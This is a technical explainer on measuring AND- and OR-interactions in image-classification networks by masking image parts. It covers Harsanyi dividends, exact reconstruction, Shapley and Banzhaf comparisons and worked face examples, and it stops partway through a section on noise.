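# AND-interactions in image-recognition networks and how masking measures them

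## What it means for a network to respond to parts together

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "face" or "dog". An AND-interaction is a joint effect of several parts of the picture on one of these scores. The effect is present when all the parts are visible and disappears when any one is missing. Researchers measure AND-interactions by masking, which means covering parts of a picture in every possible combination and comparing the resulting scores.

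The usual example is a face. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) describe a face classifier and a photograph in which the eyes, nose and mouth together add a certain amount to the score for "face". Masking any one of them removes that whole amount, even though the other two are still visible. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) make the same point with three patches of a dog's face in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*.

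### Two imaginary classifiers

Suppose that two classifiers score photographs for "face", and that both return 6 for a complete face and 0 when eyes, nose and mouth are all hidden. The additive classifier gives 2 points for each part it finds. The conjunctive classifier gives 6 points when all three parts are visible and nothing otherwise. Three parts allow eight combinations of visible and hidden, and these are the scores:

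| Visible parts | Number of combinations | Additive classifier | Conjunctive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The obvious way to find out which parts matter is to hide them one at a time and record how far the score falls. This method is called occlusion, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits it to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across the image and recorded the change in the prediction at each position. Occlusion works perfectly on the additive classifier, where hiding each of the three parts lowers the score by 2 points and the drops add up to the full score of 6.

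Hiding only the eyes, only the nose, or only the mouth lowers the conjunctive classifier's score by 6 points. These drops add up to 18, three times the credit the classifier gave for the three parts together. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that one-at-a-time occlusion attributes the full value of any joint effect to every part in the group, so it counts a joint effect of ten parts ten times.

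Dividing the drops by three would correct the total, but each part would then get 2 points, and the conjunctive classifier would look exactly like the additive one.

One limitation of occlusion is that it uses only four of the eight combinations of parts: the complete face and the three faces with one part missing. This does not include the nose alone. A third classifier could return 6 when exactly one part or all three are visible, and 0 otherwise. Its three drops would be 6, 6 and 6, the same as for the conjunctive classifier, even though it gives the full score to a nose alone.

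However, using all eight combinations does not fix the method if the result must be one number per part. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a test for such numbers called Sensitivity-n, which requires the numbers for any n parts to add up to the fall in the score when those parts are removed together. The additive classifier passes for every n, with 2 points per part. For the conjunctive classifier, n = 1 requires 6 points per part, but n = 2 requires any two parts to total 6, so no three numbers can satisfy both. According to the paper, a single number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture a nonlinear interaction.

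Giving each part 3 points is exactly right for the three pairs but misses by 3 on each single part and on the whole face. The errors add up to 12 over the seven possible deletions, which is the smallest total possible, so separate scores cannot describe even a three-part AND. An AND is a product of on-off inputs, equal to 1 only if every input is 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which comes from outside the group behind most of this literature, has a theorem on the smallest total deletion error that any per-feature score can reach on such a product. It conjectures but does not prove that this minimum grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

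A score for the set {eyes, nose, mouth} as a whole describes the conjunctive classifier. AND-interactions assign scores to sets of parts in this way.

### The vocabulary

An *input variable* is a unit of the image that the experimenter keeps or masks as a whole. In practice, people use units larger than a single pixel because each added variable doubles the number of combinations of masked and unmasked variables. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divide photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, into nine annotated parts: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. Nine variables make 512 combinations, which a computer can process quickly. A grid of 16 by 16 squares would make 2 to the power 256, a number with 78 digits.

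To mask a variable, the experimenter replaces it with a *baseline value* meant to represent missing information, such as zero or the average of that pixel over many images. The choice of baseline affects the results. The resulting picture is called a *masked state*. If N is the set of all input variables and T is a subset of N, then x_T is the version of image x that keeps the variables in T and sets all the others to their baseline values. The original picture is x_N, and the fully masked picture is x_∅.

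The network has to return one number for each masked state, and this is the *output score*, v(x_T). Most of the papers on image classifiers take the log odds of the correct class:

v(x) = log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class for image x.

A probability of 0.5 gives a log-odds score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. If the additive classifier's scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 are read as log odds, the corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and just under 1. The first visible part then adds 0.38 to the probability and the third adds less than 0.02. On the probability scale, the parts look as if they could partly replace one another, even though each adds 2 to the log odds regardless of the others. Whether parts interact therefore depends on both the network and the number chosen to measure its output.

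An *AND-interaction* is a set S of input variables with an *interaction effect* I(S), the contribution of S to the output score beyond what all its smaller subsets contribute. To compute I(S), one adds the outputs on some masked states and subtracts the outputs on others. The additive classifier has three interactions, each with a single member and an effect of 2. Single parts count as interactions so that sets of every size are treated the same way. The conjunctive classifier has one interaction, the set {eyes, nose, mouth}, with an effect of 6. Every other set, including each pair, has an effect of zero.

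Some papers write that masking a member of S "makes I(S) = 0", which can be confusing because I(S) is a fixed number for a given image. The 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues uses clearer notation, multiplying I(S) by a trigger that equals 1 when every variable in S is unmasked and 0 otherwise. Masking the nose sets the trigger to 0, which removes the effect from the sum without changing I(S).

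The *order* of an interaction is the number of variables in it, so the face example has order 3. It would have order 4 with the nine CelebA parts, because the left and right eyes are separate variables there. Order measures complexity only relative to how the image is divided, so it is risky to compare orders between studies that divide images differently.

### A property of the network, on one image

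An AND-interaction is a property of the network, not of faces. Eyes, noses and mouths appear together in almost every portrait, so they are strongly correlated in any collection of photographs. But the two imaginary classifiers could have learned from the same photographs, and only one of them would have a joint effect. A third network might have learned to use only the eyes, in which case the nose and mouth would have no effect on the score, even though they are correlated with the eyes.

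The measurement needs masked pictures because both imaginary classifiers return 6 for every complete face and so can't be distinguished using ordinary portraits alone.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that they study causality between the input and output of a deep neural network (DNN), a network with many layers, and not the true causality that may be hidden in the data. Their claim is about how the network's score changes when an experimenter changes the picture, and it requires no knowledge of how faces come about in the world.

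An interaction effect is also specific to one picture. Ren and Li's paper gives the case of a cat photograph in which the pixels on the cat's head form a pattern with a large effect. In a photograph of a bus, the pixels at the same positions will probably form no pattern and have a joint effect close to zero. The set S is the same list of positions in both pictures, so Li and Zhang include the image x when they write the effect as I(S|x). If the variables are annotated parts such as "nose" rather than positions, the same set might have a similar effect on many faces, but checking this requires measurements on many faces.

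The effect also has no particular location inside the network. Much research on neural networks looks for individual neurons, or small circuits of them, that respond to a recognisable thing. The masking experiment uses only the pictures that go in and the scores that come out, so Zhang, Ren and Lou assign interactions to the network as a whole. Two networks with entirely different wiring have identical interactions on an image if their scores agree on all of its masked states.

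### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics is older than image classifiers. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players might divide what they earn together. A game in this sense is a table that gives the worth of every possible coalition of players. Replace "player" by "input variable" and "worth of the coalition T" by "output score on x_T" and the table for the imaginary classifiers is such a game. (Game theorists set the worth of the empty coalition to zero. A real network seldom returns exactly zero for a fully masked picture, so one subtracts that output first.)

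Lloyd Shapley used unanimity games in 1953, as Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*. A unanimity game has value 1 when every member of a certain group takes part and 0 otherwise, so the conjunctive classifier is a unanimity game multiplied by 6. Shapley showed that every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. In 1959, John Harsanyi interpreted each weight as a dividend, positive or negative, that a coalition distributes to its members. Later papers on neural networks usually cite his fuller treatment, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). The interaction effect I(S) is the same quantity as the Harsanyi dividend.

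If every coalition splits its dividend equally among its members, each player receives what Shapley proposed as the value of the game to that player. This Shapley value has become a popular way to score the parts of an image, but it cannot distinguish the two imaginary classifiers, since it gives 2 points per part for both. Grabisch and Roubens made the same complaint about games in general in their 1999 paper, *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They argued that a player's value, which averages what the player adds to coalitions, does not explain why that value is large. Two players interact positively if together they are worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone, and negatively if they are worth less. If the amounts are equal, the players can act independently. Since the result may depend on who else is present, their index averages this comparison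 over all the coalitions the pair could join. They then extended the index from pairs to groups of any size. In an additive game, every such index for two or more players is zero.

Machine-learning researchers were looking for interactions in image classifiers by 2020. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) shows photographs marked with groups of interacting patches, such as the eyes of a dog and several parts of a Polaroid camera. Each group supports the class that the network chose.

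A year later, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, AAAI 2021) used the example of eyes, nose and mouth. Its introduction describes the face as a feature for detecting persons, with parts that contribute nothing individually and only count in combination. This is only an illustration, and the paper does not report scores for a face with the nose masked. Its main experiments use five kinds of network trained on two collections of English sentences. It also tests the method on thousands of made-up formulas with known groupings, where the method put the variables into the right groups at least 99.9% of the time. Images appear in a single figure, which uses a grid of 16 by 16 squares to show the surroundings that strengthen the interaction between two chosen squares. Li and Zhang's version of the face example is also hypothetical, although they also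 ran experiments on real portraits. The example defines an AND-interaction well, but it is not evidence that any trained network has this particular one.

The 2021 paper also measured something slightly different from I(S). It combined all the interactions within a group into one number, because calculating a separate effect for every set seemed to require too much computation. Ren and Li's paper of the same year went back to separate effects, with one Harsanyi dividend for each set, and the later work builds on that definition.

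Nearly all of these authors belong to Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the group has produced most of the later work on AND-interactions in image networks. In their 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues count more than fifteen publications in three years. The people who proposed the measure have therefore also run most of its tests, so a result from anyone else, for or against, deserves extra attention.

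## Computing the effect of a combination from masked outputs

An interaction effect excludes what smaller sets already contribute, so the calculation starts with single parts, then moves to pairs, then triples. In the formulas below, the eyes count as one input variable, v(en) is the output score when only the eyes and nose are visible, and v(∅) is the output score when the whole picture is masked.

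### From single parts to triples

The effect of a single part is the change it makes to a fully masked picture:

I(e) = v(e) − v(∅)

For a pair, one takes the score on both parts and subtracts the fully masked output and the two single effects. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, set out this step for games in general:

I(en) = v(en) − v(∅) − I(e) − I(n) = v(en) − v(e) − v(n) + v(∅)

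The formula adds the fully masked output, v(∅), because v(e) and v(n) each contain it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many. The formula can also be grouped as [v(en) − v(n)] − [v(e) − v(∅)], which is the amount the eyes add to the output when the nose is visible, minus the amount they add when it is hidden. The effect is positive if the eyes add more when the nose is visible.

For the triple, one subtracts the three single effects and the three pair effects as well as v(∅). After substitution, this leaves

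I(enm) = v(enm) − v(en) − v(em) − v(nm) + v(e) + v(n) + v(m) − v(∅)

The signs follow the inclusion–exclusion rule, which people use to count overlapping groups without counting anyone twice. For a set S of any size, the formula is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T)

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The output for T gets a plus sign if T leaves out an even number of the variables in S and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. An effect of order k uses 2^k outputs, so a pair needs four masked states and a triple needs eight. Everything outside S is hidden in all of these states.

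The papers define the effect of the empty set differently. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren et al.) applies the formula to it as well, so I(∅) = v(∅), the output for the fully masked image. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren et al.) first subtracts v(∅) from every output, so I(∅) = 0. This choice doesn't change the effect of any other set, because half of the signs in the formula are plus and half are minus, so the subtracted constant cancels out. When I(∅) = 0, v(∅) has to be added as a separate term when summing the effects to recover the original output.

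### A face worked out in full

Suppose that a classifier gives the following (invented) log-odds scores to the eight masked versions of a portrait.

| Visible parts | Output score | Calculation | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| Eyes | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 |
| Nose | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| Eyes, nose | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Eyes, mouth | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 0.1 |
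| Nose, mouth | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 | 0 |
| Eyes, nose, mouth | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0 | 1.3 |

The seven effects add up to 2.0, the score of the complete face. The single parts contribute 0.4 of this and the pairs 0.3. The remaining 1.3, about two thirds of the score, appears only when all three parts are visible. The nose and mouth have no effect as a pair, because their joint score of 0.2 is the sum of their individual scores.

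All eight scores fit into one short expression if e, n and m are switches that equal 1 when the part is visible and 0 when it is masked:

v = 0.2e + 0.1n + 0.1m + 0.2en + 0.1em + 1.3enm

A product such as enm equals 1 only if all of its switches equal 1, so it serves as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe a network with a logical model of the same form, plus a second sum for OR-interactions.

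Masking the mouth sets m to 0. The expression then gives 0.5, as in the table, so the score falls by 1.5. This is more than the triple's effect of 1.3 because masking the mouth also removes the mouth's own effect of 0.1 and the eyes–mouth pair's effect of 0.1.

The 2025 paper *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* gives the general rule. The amount a part adds to a group of visible parts is the sum of the effects of every set made up of that part and any members of the group, including none. So the mouth adds 0.1 to a blank picture, 0.2 to a picture of the eyes, 0.1 to a picture of the nose and 1.5 to a picture of the eyes and nose.

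Hiding the nose instead lowers the score by 1.6, and hiding the eyes lowers it by 1.8. The three drops add up to 4.9 on a face that scored 2.0, because the sum includes every pair effect twice and the triple effect three times. Dividing by three corrected the same overcounting in the conjunctive classifier, but it doesn't work here because the total also includes effects of other orders.

### Why the effects add up, and why no other numbers do

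In the example the effects inside any set of visible parts, plus the fully masked output, give back the score on that set. This is exact reconstruction:

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S ⊆ T, S ≠ ∅} I(S)

We can prove this by writing u(T) for v(x_T) − v(x_∅), replacing each I(S) with its formula, and counting how often each output occurs in the total. For example, in the sum for the complete face, u(e) has a plus sign in I(e) and I(enm) and a minus sign in I(en) and I(em), so it cancels.

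The general case works in the same way. Let L be a subset of T that lacks d of its members. The output u(L) occurs in I(S) for every set S that contains L and lies inside T. There are "d choose k" such sets with k members more than L, and in each of them u(L) has the sign (−1)^k. The total is

Σ_{k=0}^{d} (d choose k) (−1)^k = (1 − 1)^d

which is 0 unless d is 0. So every output cancels except u(T) itself, which occurs once. Mathematicians call this result Möbius inversion.

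The effects I(S) are the only numbers that add up correctly on every masked state. Suppose the numbers J(S) also do. When only the eyes are visible, the sum contains a single unknown, so J(e) must equal v(e) − v(∅), which is I(e). The same goes for the nose. When both are visible, J(en) is the only unknown left, so it must equal I(en). Each larger set adds one equation and one unknown, so J and I agree everywhere. Ren and colleagues prove this by induction in the supplement to *Defining and Quantifying*, and a later paper by their colleagues also credits the result to Grabisch and Roubens. Shapley's result about unanimity games is the same statement in the language of game theory.

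Because the masked outputs uniquely determine the effects, the calculation involves no fitting. Two laboratories with the same masked outputs will get the same effects, so any disagreement must come from how they divided the image, what they replaced the masked parts with, or which output they read.

Uniqueness also connects the measure to the Taylor series. In *Where We Have Arrived*, Ren and colleagues expand the network's output around the baseline as a sum of products of powers of (x_i − b_i), where x_i is the value of variable i and b_i its baseline. Masking variable i sets x_i − b_i to zero and so removes every term that contains it. Grouped by the variables they contain, the terms add up to the right output on every masked state, so by uniqueness each group must equal I(S). A term in (x_1 − b_1)²(x_2 − b_2) therefore counts towards the pair {1, 2}, even though its degree is three.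 Many image networks are piecewise linear and strictly have no higher derivatives, so Ren and colleagues use finite differences for them, whereas the subset formula needs no derivatives.

### Sharing the effects among single parts

Written as a formula, the equal split that gives part i its Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ_{S containing i} I(S) / |S|

The usual definition of the Shapley value starts from a blank picture, reveals the parts one at a time in random order, and credits each part with the change in the score when it appears. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. The two definitions agree because an AND-interaction adds its effect when its last member appears. In a random order, each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/|S| of the effect on average.

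For the worked face, this gives:

- Eyes: 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/2 + 1.3/3 ≈ 0.78
- Nose: 0.1 + 0.2/2 + 0/2 + 1.3/3 ≈ 0.63
- Mouth: 0.1 + 0.1/2 + 0/2 + 1.3/3 ≈ 0.58

Before rounding, the three values total 2.0. The mouth's value can be checked by averaging what it adds in each of the six orders. It adds 0.1 in each of the two orders where it comes first and 1.5 in each of the two where it comes last. In the other two, it adds 0.2 when it follows only the eyes and 0.1 when it follows only the nose. The six amounts total 3.5, so their average is 0.58.

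The three Shapley values rank the parts sensibly. But the classifier gives the face without its mouth a score of 0.5, while somebody who saw only those values might expect 0.78 + 0.63, or about 1.4. The next table compares the worked classifier with two others that have the same Shapley values. One adds up the three values. The other has only pair effects: 0.83 for eyes and nose, 0.73 for eyes and mouth, and 0.43 for nose and mouth.

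| Visible parts | Worked classifier | Parts only | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nose | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Eyes, nose | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| Eyes, mouth | 0.4 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| Nose, mouth | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| Eyes, nose, mouth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Finding all games with a given Shapley value is known in game theory as the inverse problem. Grabisch solves it in *Bases and transforms of set functions* with the kind of algebra used here. Three Shapley values put three conditions on seven effects, so the solutions have four free parameters. For the nine facial parts in the CelebA photographs, there are nine conditions on 511 effects, which leaves 502 free parameters.

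Equal shares are also only one option. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of scores, the Harsanyi set, that divide each set's effect among its members in any proportions, as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to one. If the entire 1.3 went to the eyes, the scores would be 1.65, 0.2 and 0.15, and they would still total 2.0. Il Idrissi and colleagues also say it is unclear how to interpret the equal split meaningfully when the "players" are features of a model.

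Other scores don't preserve the total. The Banzhaf value averages what a part adds over all combinations of the other parts, weighting each combination equally. According to *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), this gives each member half of a pair effect but only a quarter of a triple effect. The mouth gets 0.475, and the three parts together get 1.675 instead of 2.0.

The mouth's score is 0.1 when it is shown alone, 0.475 by Banzhaf, 0.58 by Shapley and 1.5 by occlusion. All four scores combine the same effects but weight the joint ones differently. If every joint effect were zero, all four methods would return the mouth's own effect, which is why they agree on the additive classifier. A large gap between the scores is a sign of joint effects, but it does not identify the parts involved.

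### The seven axioms

Papers on the measure usually list seven properties that it satisfies, which they call axioms, as in game theory. Ren and colleagues list them as efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, anonymity, recursive, and interaction distribution.

Efficiency is exact reconstruction applied to the complete picture. The dummy axiom requires that a part have no joint effect with any other if it adds the same amount to the score whatever else is visible. Symmetry requires that two parts have the same joint effects with the remaining parts if they change the score in the same way in every context. Anonymity requires that renumbering the parts change nothing. Any reasonable measure should satisfy these four axioms, and they don't help much in interpreting a result, for which the remaining three are more useful.

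If a function returns a value c when all the parts in a set T are visible and 0 otherwise, the interaction distribution axiom requires the measure to give c to T and zero to every other set. This follows from uniqueness, since these numbers reproduce every output and no others can. The measure is therefore correct for a pure AND, such as the conjunctive classifier with its single effect of 6.

Under the recursive axiom, the effect of a set with one more part is the effect of the original set when that part is visible, minus its effect when that part is masked. In the worked face example, the eyes and nose have an effect of 0.2 when the mouth is masked. With the mouth visible in all four pictures, the same calculation gives 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5. The effect of the combination of eyes, nose and mouth is therefore 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

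The nose and mouth have a joint effect of zero in the table, which is computed from pictures with the eyes hidden. With the eyes visible, their effect is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the classifier does not treat them independently in that case. I(S) therefore describes how the parts in S work together when everything else is missing, and they may work together differently on the complete face. A theorem in the same supplement shows that the joint effect of a group in a visible context is the sum of I over all sets that combine the group with any subset of the context. For one pair among the nine CelebA parts, with the other seven visible, that is a sum of 128 effects.

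Linearity means that if one score is the sum of two others, its effects are the sums of theirs. For example, averaging the log odds of two networks also averages their effects. The property does not extend to converting the score to another scale. The additive classifier of the previous section adds 2 to the log odds for each part, so it has no joint effects on that scale. On the scale of odds, p / (1 − p), each part multiplies the score by e², or about 7.39. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) proves that when parts multiply a score in this way, starting from 1, the effect of every set is the product of the effects of its members. Each single part of the classifier's input then has an effect of 6.39, each pair about 40.8 and the triple about 260.8, which is 65% of the total rise.

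The axioms show that the measure is internally consistent. Ren and colleagues write that the axioms demonstrate its trustworthiness, but exact reconstruction alone fully determines I(S), so the other six properties follow from it and hold for any table of scores, however the scores arose. Il Idrissi and colleagues make a related criticism of the axioms behind the Shapley value, which specify how a method combines the values of coalitions but not which values to use.

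### What holds for any function at all

The first eight digits of the square root of 3, 1.7320508, can serve as arbitrary scores for, in order, no parts, eyes, nose, mouth, eyes and nose, eyes and mouth, nose and mouth, and the complete face. The formula gives effects of 6, 2 and 1 for the single parts, −9, −3 and −4 for the pairs, and 14 for the triple. Added to the fully masked score of 1, these effects give 8, the score for the complete face. With the mouth masked, the sum is 1 + 6 + 2 − 9 = 0, which matches the score for eyes and nose.

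Exact reconstruction works even without a network or a face. It also works for a trained network, one with random weights, and one that has learned nothing useful. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) uses the same identity to divide the energy of a group of cooperating agents.

Papers about networks can make the theorem sound stronger than it is. In *Defining and Quantifying*, Ren and colleagues state that the full set of effects "faithfully encodes the inference logic of the DNN" because it matches the output on all 2 to the power n masked pictures. But matching that many outputs takes an equally large set of effects. For the portrait, seven effects and the fully masked score replace eight scores, so the decomposition rearranges the table without compressing it. The paper also notes that the match is exact for any choice of baseline values, and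 that only the sizes of the effects change. A perfect match is therefore not evidence that the baseline is a good one.

The AND behaviour of a single effect is also automatic. Masking the nose in the worked face removes the 1.3 from the sum because the decomposition counts an effect only when all its parts are unmasked. The 14 in the example with the digits of the square root of 3 disappears for the same reason. Every network passes this test, so passing it is not evidence that a network has learned to look for eyes, nose and mouth together.

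An experiment can show how large the effects are and how many of them are large. None of the seven effects in the digit example is close to zero, and the algebra allows a network with nine input variables to have 511 sizeable effects, so when researchers report that a trained network has only a few, they are reporting a measurement. Whether those few are units of the network's reasoning is disputed. Li and Zhang argue that they are, based on other evidence, such as the recurrence of the same interactions across images.

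Even the number of large effects depends on choosing ANDs to describe the scores. A table of scores can be written as a sum of AND terms in only one way, but other kinds of term reproduce it just as exactly. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, presents four alternatives to the plain list of scores, including the Möbius form used here. Grabisch adds Walsh functions, which equal 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or an odd number of the parts in a set are visible. Describing the conjunctive classifier takes a single AND term, with an effect of 6, or all eight possible Walsh terms, each of size 0.75.

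Some classifiers can be described with fewer Walsh terms than AND effects. One example is the classifier from the previous section that returns 6 when exactly one part or all three are visible, and 0 otherwise. Its two Walsh terms are a constant of 3 and a term of size 3 that changes sign each time another part becomes visible. It has seven AND effects, which are 6 for each part, −12 for each pair and 24 for the triple.

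## Parts that can replace each other: negative effects and OR-interactions

A negative interaction effect between two parts means that each adds less to the score when the other is visible. *Discrete Signal Processing with Set Functions* (2020) uses the term substitutability for two items that are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complementarity for two that are worth more.

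Very different classifiers can have the same negative effect. For example, a face classifier that needs only one eye might return 1 whether it receives the left eye, the right eye or both. A cat classifier's score might not change when pointed ears or a long snout appear alone, but fall by 1 when both appear, because the animal is then probably a fox.

| Visible parts | Face classifier (left eye, right eye) | Cat classifier (ears, snout) |
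|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First part only | 1 | 0 |
| Second part only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | −1 |
| Effect of the pair | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1 |

Telling the two cases apart requires the single effects as well as the pair effect. When the first part is already visible, revealing the second changes the score by the second part's own effect plus the pair effect. For the second eye, this change is 1 − 1 = 0, so the eye is redundant. For the snout, it is 0 − 1 = −1, so the combination counts against "cat".

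A negative effect can also come from the choice of output. Two parts of the additive classifier have no joint effect in log odds, but on the probability scale their joint effect is about 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

The sign is harder to interpret for larger sets. If any one of three spots on a dog's coat is enough to add 1 to the score, each spot has an effect of +1, each pair −1 and the triple +1. The triple's +1 is a correction, since the single effects add up to 3, the pairs take away 3, and the triple brings the total back to 1. Seen alone, though, it looks like the effect of a conjunction.

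For n interchangeable parts with switches x_1 to x_n, the score is

v = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) … (1 − x_n)

Multiplying this out gives one term for every non-empty set of parts, with a coefficient of +1 if the set has an odd number of parts and −1 if it has an even number. The AND description therefore needs 2^n − 1 terms. For ten patches, the rule that any one patch is enough becomes 1,023 effects, all of size 1.

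### The OR effect

An OR-interaction expresses this rule in a single term. It is a set of parts whose effect counts when at least one of them is visible. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both kinds of interaction with a photograph of a dog. Patches showing the nose, tongue and cheek form an AND-interaction for the snout, while two patches of spotted coat form an OR-interaction because either patch is enough to show the speckles.

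The definition comes from a short technical note by Li and Zhang (2023), *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*. For a non-empty set S,

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_(N∖T))

Here N∖T means all the parts except those in T, so T is now the set of hidden parts. For the two eyes, the formula gives:

- Left eye: v(both) − v(right) = 1 − 1 = 0
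- Right eye: v(both) − v(left) = 1 − 1 = 0
- Both eyes: −v(both) + v(right) + v(left) − v(∅) = −1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 1

One OR-interaction of +1 thus replaces the three AND effects of +1, +1 and −1.

Ren and colleagues show that the OR formula is the AND formula with presence and absence exchanged. Let w(T) be the score when the parts in T are hidden and all others are visible. Applying the AND formula to w and changing the sign gives I_or(S). Hiding one eye leaves the face classifier's score unchanged, and hiding both lowers it by 1 point, so hiding the two eyes forms an AND-interaction with an effect of −1. Changing the sign gives the eyes an OR effect of +1.

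Because of this exchange, what holds for AND effects also holds for OR effects. They reproduce the output on every masked state, and no other numbers do so with OR terms alone:

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S: S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S)

An AND effect is calculated from pictures in which everything outside S is hidden, while an OR effect is calculated from pictures in which everything outside S is visible. For a single part, the OR effect is the drop in score when only that part is hidden, which is what occlusion measures. For a pair, it is the drop when both parts are hidden, minus the sum of the drops from hiding each part alone.

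Conversely, the OR description is the longer one for the conjunctive classifier, which has one AND effect of 6 but seven OR effects: 6 for each part, −6 for each pair and 6 for the triple. The three single-part effects are the same drops of 6 that made occlusion overcount the score.

A decade before the Shanghai group, Chakrabarty and Huang (2012) used the same formula in *Testing Coverage Functions*. They study functions in which each item covers certain elements, each element has a non-negative weight, and the value of a group is the total weight of the elements its members cover, with each element counted once. They prove that a non-negative function is of this kind exactly when all its coefficients under the formula are non-negative. Their formula matches the OR effect when the fully masked score is zero. If a classifier's OR effects are all non-negative, its score on that image therefore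 behaves like the total evidence in the visible parts, with shared evidence counted once. A single negative OR effect rules this out. *Discrete Signal Processing with Set Functions* also allows negative weights and a constant offset, and every set function can then be written in this form.

Chakrabarty and Huang also construct functions that have negative coefficients on nearly all sets but take exponentially many evaluations to distinguish from a coverage function. A few masked pictures are therefore not always enough to show that parts are merely redundant.

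### Dividing the score between AND and OR

A network might rely on a conjunction for the snout and on interchangeable patches for the coat. Li and Zhang therefore divide each masked output into two pieces, one described by AND effects and the other by OR effects:

v_and(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) − γ_T

The number γ_T is free, and there is one for each masked state. The AND formula applied to v_and gives the AND effects, and the OR formula applied to v_or gives the OR effects. The γ terms cancel when the two pieces are added, so every choice of γ reproduces the network's outputs. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) writes the combined reconstruction as

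v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S ⊆ T, S ≠ ∅} I_and(S) + Σ_{S: S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S)

There are now almost twice as many effects as outputs, so the outputs no longer determine the effects. Li and Zhang choose the γ values that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty in the LASSO method because it tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero.

For the two eyes, assigning the whole score to the AND part gives effects whose absolute values add up to 3. Splitting every output equally between the AND and OR parts gives AND effects of ½, ½ and −½ and an OR effect of ½, for a total of 2. Assigning everything to the OR part gives a total of 1. No split can give a lower total, because the signed effects must add up to the difference between the complete and fully masked scores, which is 1. The minimisation therefore selects the OR-interaction.

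Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, justify this choice by Occam's razor, on the grounds that people usually consider the simplest explanation the most faithful one. Their example is a function of five on-off variables:

f = (x_1 AND x_2 AND x_3) + (x_2 AND x_3) + (x_3 AND x_4) + (x_4 OR x_5)

The function can be described with three AND-interactions and one OR-interaction, or with six AND-interactions, one of them negative. The four-term version is easier to understand and matches how the function was written. It also has the smaller sum of absolute effects, 4 against 6.

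This is a good reason to prefer the shorter description, but it is not evidence about the network. Both descriptions give the same output on all 32 masked states, so no further masking experiment could show which one the network uses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 preprint that AND-OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network has learned, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

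### Allowing a small error

Because the effects must reconstruct the outputs exactly, they must also account for every small irregularity in them. Chen and colleagues find that if each output has independent noise with variance σ², an effect of order k has noise variance 2^k σ², because it adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. At order 9, that is 512 times the noise variance of a single output.

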